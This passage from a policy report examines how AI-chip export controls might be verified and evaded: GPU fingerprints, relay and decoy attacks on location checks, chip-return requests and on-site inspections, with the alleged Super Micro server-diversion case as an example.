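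When the attacker is a state, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes supply-chain compromise as a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. A back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging could affect a whole production run, and if it leaked signing keys, the owner would not need a microscope to extract them from the chip.

Unique keys also make it easier to recover from a theft. When a verifier checks a GPU's certificates, it asks an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked. Nvidia could revoke one stolen key without affecting other customers, whereas revoking a key shared by a whole model would also make every honest owner's chips fail verification. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and a decoy's replies look exactly like an honest chip's.

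## Physical fingerprints and inspections as answers to copied keys, 2026

An owner can copy a signing key onto a decoy, so Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by the small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. Export-control researchers propose inspecting the chips in person or asking owners to return some of them.

### A race between processor units

Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, has 132 processor units that share memory. Tee and Happel have these units compete at the same time to read a shared counter and add one to it, so the fastest reads 0, the next reads 1, and so on. The order depends on tiny timing differences inside the chip. The list of values read over many rounds serves as a fingerprint.

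This toy version has three units and two rounds. The counter does not reset between rounds, so the second starts at 3. The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the differences between their entries.

| | Round 1 (units 1, 2, 3) | Round 2 (units 1, 2, 3) | Distance from the registered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A, registered | 0, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 5 | – |
| GPU A, later | 0, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
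| GPU B | 2, 0, 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 8 |

If a chip always produced the same fingerprint, its owner could record it once and load it onto a decoy. The landmark therefore sends a seed, a random number that determines which of a unit's many threads takes part in each round and how long it waits before reading the counter. A check works as follows:

1. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer runs the race with many random seeds and stores the results.
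2. After the sale, the landmark picks a seed that it has never sent to this chip, starts its clock and sends the seed.
3. The chip runs the race and returns the values.
4. The landmark compares them with the stored results and checks that the reply arrived in time.

Using each seed only once makes registration slow. Tee and Happel registered eight runs per seed, and a run takes about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, registering enough seeds for five years of daily checks would take almost 12 hours per chip, and weekly checks would need about 1.7 hours. The stored results must also remain secret, because a thief could load them onto a decoy, as with a copied key.

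### How reliably the race identifies a chip

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as registered and tried to match the other two. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly.

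These are good results for a first attempt, but a landmark's task is harder. In the experiment, every fingerprint came from one of 24 known chips, and the program only had to pick the closest match. A landmark has to decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to accept, because even a forgery has a closest match. If 1.2% of single runs failed, each round of checks on a fleet of 10,000 chips would produce about 120 false alarms. Paired runs had a perfect score, but its 95% confidence interval reaches down to 98.5%, which would still allow 150 false alarms per round.

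Tee and Happel also don't know whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, changes in temperature and years of use. Alpay and Başaran (2026) provide some evidence from a related method in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. They measured how long each processor unit took to read from the chip's cache. The average for each unit hardly changed during an hour at full load, but the finer details did. A program trained on an idle chip to recognise its individual units was right only 8.5% of the time when the chip was busy. Training it under load raised this to 91.4%. A manufacturer might therefore have to register each chip under several conditions, as Tee and Happel suggest.

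Some fingerprints do not identify individual chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses small rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic to identify its model, so another GPU of the same model would pass.

The owner of a diverted chip can run the race on as many seeds as he likes and use the results to build a simulation. The method is secure only if no simulation can produce the right fingerprint in time. Tee and Happel call this a difficult condition and have not shown that their race meets it. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could still face a new one at the next check.

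### A slow fingerprint leaves room for a relay

Even a perfect fingerprint does not stop a relay. An accomplice near the landmark forwards the seed to the diverted GPU, which runs the race and returns a genuine result. Only the added delay can reveal the relay, and the landmark has to detect that delay within a reply that takes almost three seconds.

If the owner makes the GPU run 1% faster, he saves 29 ms. At about 100 km of fibre per millisecond, the GPU could then be 2,900 km farther away, which is more than the distance from Shenzhen to Singapore (about 2,600 km). The table shows the extra distance for runs of different lengths.

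| Length of the run | 0.1% faster | 1% faster | 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s | 290 km | 2,900 km | Anywhere on Earth |
| 100 ms | 10 km | 100 km | 1,000 km |
| 1 ms | 0.1 km | 1 km | 10 km |

Tee and Happel warn that an owner could hide a relay by overclocking the chip or improving the program, and that honest variation in running time could also hide one. But they do not report how much the running time varied, and they did not test any speed-ups. To limit the slack to 100 km, the landmark's estimate of the fastest possible time for a 2.9-second run would have to be accurate to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. Overclocking might also spoil the fingerprint by changing the order in which the units reach the counter, but nobody seems to have tested this.

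A much shorter race would help, but it would also give the landmark less data for recognising the chip. The most useful next measurement is probably how short the race can be.

Adding a fast signature to the slow race does not stop an owner who has copied the key, because a decoy can sign within the time limit while the GPU runs the race abroad. The combination does remove one advantage of a decoy, since the diverted GPU must now be connected and ready to run the race whenever a landmark sends a challenge.

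### The claim that a fingerprint closes the relay gap

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay combine a fingerprint with network timing. Their program builds a latency map of the die by measuring how many clock cycles each processor unit takes to read from different parts of the memory. During six hours at full load, the map of an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, typically varied by only 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average read time.

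The map also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but these are different products with different numbers of processor units. Alpay and Başaran made a harder comparison between two L40s. The two chips' average reading times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns across their units differed enough for a program to tell them apart every time. Two chips are too few to show how often chips in a large fleet would have confusingly similar maps.

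To locate a rented B200, Alpay and Alpay timed its host computer's replies to RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at known places. After they discarded one impossible result, measurements from the remaining 168 devices placed the host within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. A certificate records the latency map and the network times, with hashes that reveal any later change.

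Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a relay could defeat a check based only on network timing, because a second machine in a permitted place could supply the quick answers. "The fingerprint closes that gap," they write, because the second machine cannot produce the registered GPU's map.

Their design does not seem to support this claim, because the GPU takes no part in the timed exchange. The B200's host did not answer ordinary pings, so the devices timed its response on an open network port. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, while a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds. An owner could therefore have different machines answer the two parts. The following attack is an inference from the published design, and nobody appears to have tried it:

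1. The owner installs an ordinary server at the claimed site and keeps the GPU abroad.
2. The server answers the network measurements in under a millisecond.
3. The verifier sends the program that measures the latency map, and the server forwards it to the GPU.
4. The GPU times its own memory with its own clock, so the distance to the server does not affect the map.
5. The server returns the map, which matches the registered one.

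Both measurements are genuine and the hashes match, but the hashes show only that nobody has altered the data since it was hashed, not that it all came from one machine. The fraud is the same when a host answers a landmark's pings and the chip only authenticates the connection, except that here a fingerprint replaces the chip's signature.

As described, the certificate also lacks a fresh challenge that would change the map, a weakness that Tee and Happel's seeds avoid. An owner who controls the host could measure the map once, ship the GPU abroad and return the stored numbers with a little added noise.

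Alpay and Alpay are more cautious elsewhere. They say their guarantees are weaker than those of confidential computing, which they prefer where it is available. The certificate does not prove that the firmware is intact, and a host can refuse to run the program or cut the power. At best, it can locate a GPU to a metropolitan area. They conclude that the certificate checks identity and coarse location "for cooperative hosts". That may suit a customer checking whether a cloud company has delivered the promised GPU, but the owner of a diverted chip is not a cooperative host.

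Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish more clearly between identifying a chip and locating it, and they class Tee and Happel's fingerprint as a way to identify it. Combining the two securely requires the landmark to time a short computation that only the registered GPU can do.

### Measures that do not depend on the key

Other measures could reveal fraud even after the owner has copied the key. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026), Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald rate several that the US government could introduce within about a year. The table adds an assessment, not theirs, of whether each measure would expose a relay or a decoy.

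| Measure | Exposes a relay? | Exposes a decoy? | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for one key in two places | No | Only if the diverted chip also uses its key online | Not rated |
| Revoking stolen keys | No | No, but it disables a decoy that somebody has found | Not rated |
| Tamper-evident housing | No | No, but it makes copying the key harder | Not rated |
| Registry of chips | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not rated separately |
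| Short-notice return of named chips | Yes, if the chip cannot get back in time | Yes, on the same condition | High |
| Site inspection | Yes, if inspectors test the chips | Yes, on the same condition | High |
| Video inspection | Sometimes | Sometimes | Medium |

Suppose a key signs within 100 km of Singapore and, ten minutes later, within 1,000 km of Taipei. The two circles are more than 2,000 km apart, and no chip can travel that far in ten minutes, so somebody must have copied the key. The constant passport checks that Desmedt and colleagues considered in 1987 use the same principle.

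But the owner of a diverted chip can keep it offline and sign only with the decoy. Even if the diverted chip does answer, the owner can delay its replies until the circles overlap. The comparison therefore catches careless owners, such as those whose customers in China request an attestation from a diverted chip. It cannot catch a relay, because a relay leaves the key in only one chip.

Revoking a decoy's key stops the decoy, but the diverted chip keeps working unless it needs a regularly renewed licence to run. Revocation would also disable an honest owner's chip if a thief had copied its key, so that owner would need a way to register the chip again.

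A sealed housing could erase the key when somebody opens it, which would make a decoy much harder to create. A cheaper housing might only show damage, so an inspector would have to check it in person. Neither kind prevents an owner from shipping the sealed chip abroad and relaying its signatures. Monfared and colleagues say that current commercial GPUs lack even tamper-evident ways to monitor their use.

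A landmark could also make decoys more expensive by setting puzzles that suit a GPU far better than an ordinary processor. Monfared and colleagues tested such puzzles, including large matrix multiplications. If 10,000 chips had to solve one at the same moment, a dozen ordinary servers could no longer stand in for them. However, a correct answer does not show which GPU produced it or where, so a distant GPU could do the work and send the answer to the decoy. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as signs of use and do not claim they would withstand a determined attacker.

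A central registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and, ideally, approved location. Results from landmarks and inspectors have to be checked against the registry, which cannot detect fraud by itself. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Commerce Department's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are now at a site. Extending the registry to resold chips would require help from foreign companies and governments.

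### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department pick serial numbers from the registry at random and give the owners 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would examine each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

Neither a relay nor a decoy can produce the chip itself. Random selection also makes the method efficient. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is about

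1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of requesting at least one missing chip, the department would need 5 requests if half the chips are missing, 29 if a tenth are missing and 299 if a hundredth are missing. The same numbers apply to inspectors who test a random sample on site.

Data centres already remove faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year, and they expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this work. The increase depends on how many chips are sampled. A site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 29 return requests would add nearly two thirds to that number, though the total would still be small. The department could lend owners replacements while the requested chips are away.

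The deadline seems too generous for countries close to China. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so an owner could have someone bring back one chip within a day. Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use established carriers such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country, but that person could hand it in at a local branch. Requesting several dozen chips at once would make it harder to bring them all back in time.

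The staff would also have to recognise a false chip with a genuine serial number. A fingerprint could help, and its slowness would not matter. If inspectors put the chip into their own computer, with no network connection, they know where it is and can take as long as they like to run the race. This is a practical version of the shielded box that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 1991. A copied key would not help the owner, who would have no way to connect the decoy.

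### Inspections and the replica servers

On-site inspections are the most established method, but they are slow and expensive. Inspectors would first compare the export licence, inventory and rack plan, then check a random sample of serial numbers and photograph the equipment. Serial numbers are easy to forge, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for a first check and confirming the result with an attestation from a running chip. If the owner may have copied keys, inspectors would have to make sure the attestation came from the chip in front of them.

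In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the group sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes.

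To hide this, the defendants allegedly displayed thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. The manufacturer's auditors inspected one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

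*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the government inspection to December 2025. According to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and the group produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

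Most of this remains unproven. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

The alleged trick would have failed against an inspector who switched on a few servers and requested signatures from their chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, examine the stickers and check the identity of everyone who accompanies them. A landmark would not have helped while the servers were supposedly in storage, since boxed chips cannot respond to pings. An inspection shows only where the chips are on that day, as Nvidia learned when its inspectors returned to a data centre in Singapore and found it empty.

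Video inspections cost less, but the owner's staff or equipment supplies the footage. Avellar and Grunewald recommend giving random instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code, because AI can now generate convincing live video. Even an authentic video of a running server does not show which chip is inside.

### Deterrence or false assurance

Avellar and Grunewald think imperfect checks are worth having if they make smuggling more expensive, and that smugglers' costs add up when regulators combine several checks. Regulators would monitor chips continuously with pings, follow up on anomalies with video inspections, and send inspectors to the most suspicious sites. The Commerce Department has few staff, so a cheap method that narrows the search is attractive.

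But they may rate the pings too generously. They rate the pings "high", defined as difficult to evade even for well-resourced organisations linked to a state, yet they also describe how such an organisation could evade them using private fibre or captured landmarks. Their "medium" rating, defined as meaningful assurance that a sophisticated actor could still get around, fits better. They say that the ratings reflect their own judgement, not tests.

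Nuclear inspections offer a warning about relying on such checks against a state. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on inspecting individual facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Monfared and colleagues see a similar problem in computing, where makers of protected hardware assume that attackers are weaker than they are in practice.

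Both views can be right, because the value of a passed check as evidence depends on the owner. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an owner has diverted his chips, and that honest owners pass 95% of the time. If a smuggler with little money would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of diversion to 5%. If the owner might instead be working for a state whose decoys always pass, the chance after a pass is about 21%. That pass is of no use to the regulator, and it does harm if he cancels an inspection because of it.

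Inspectors sent only where the pings look wrong will miss a good decoy, because it never produces an anomaly. Some return requests and visits therefore have to go to sites with perfect records.
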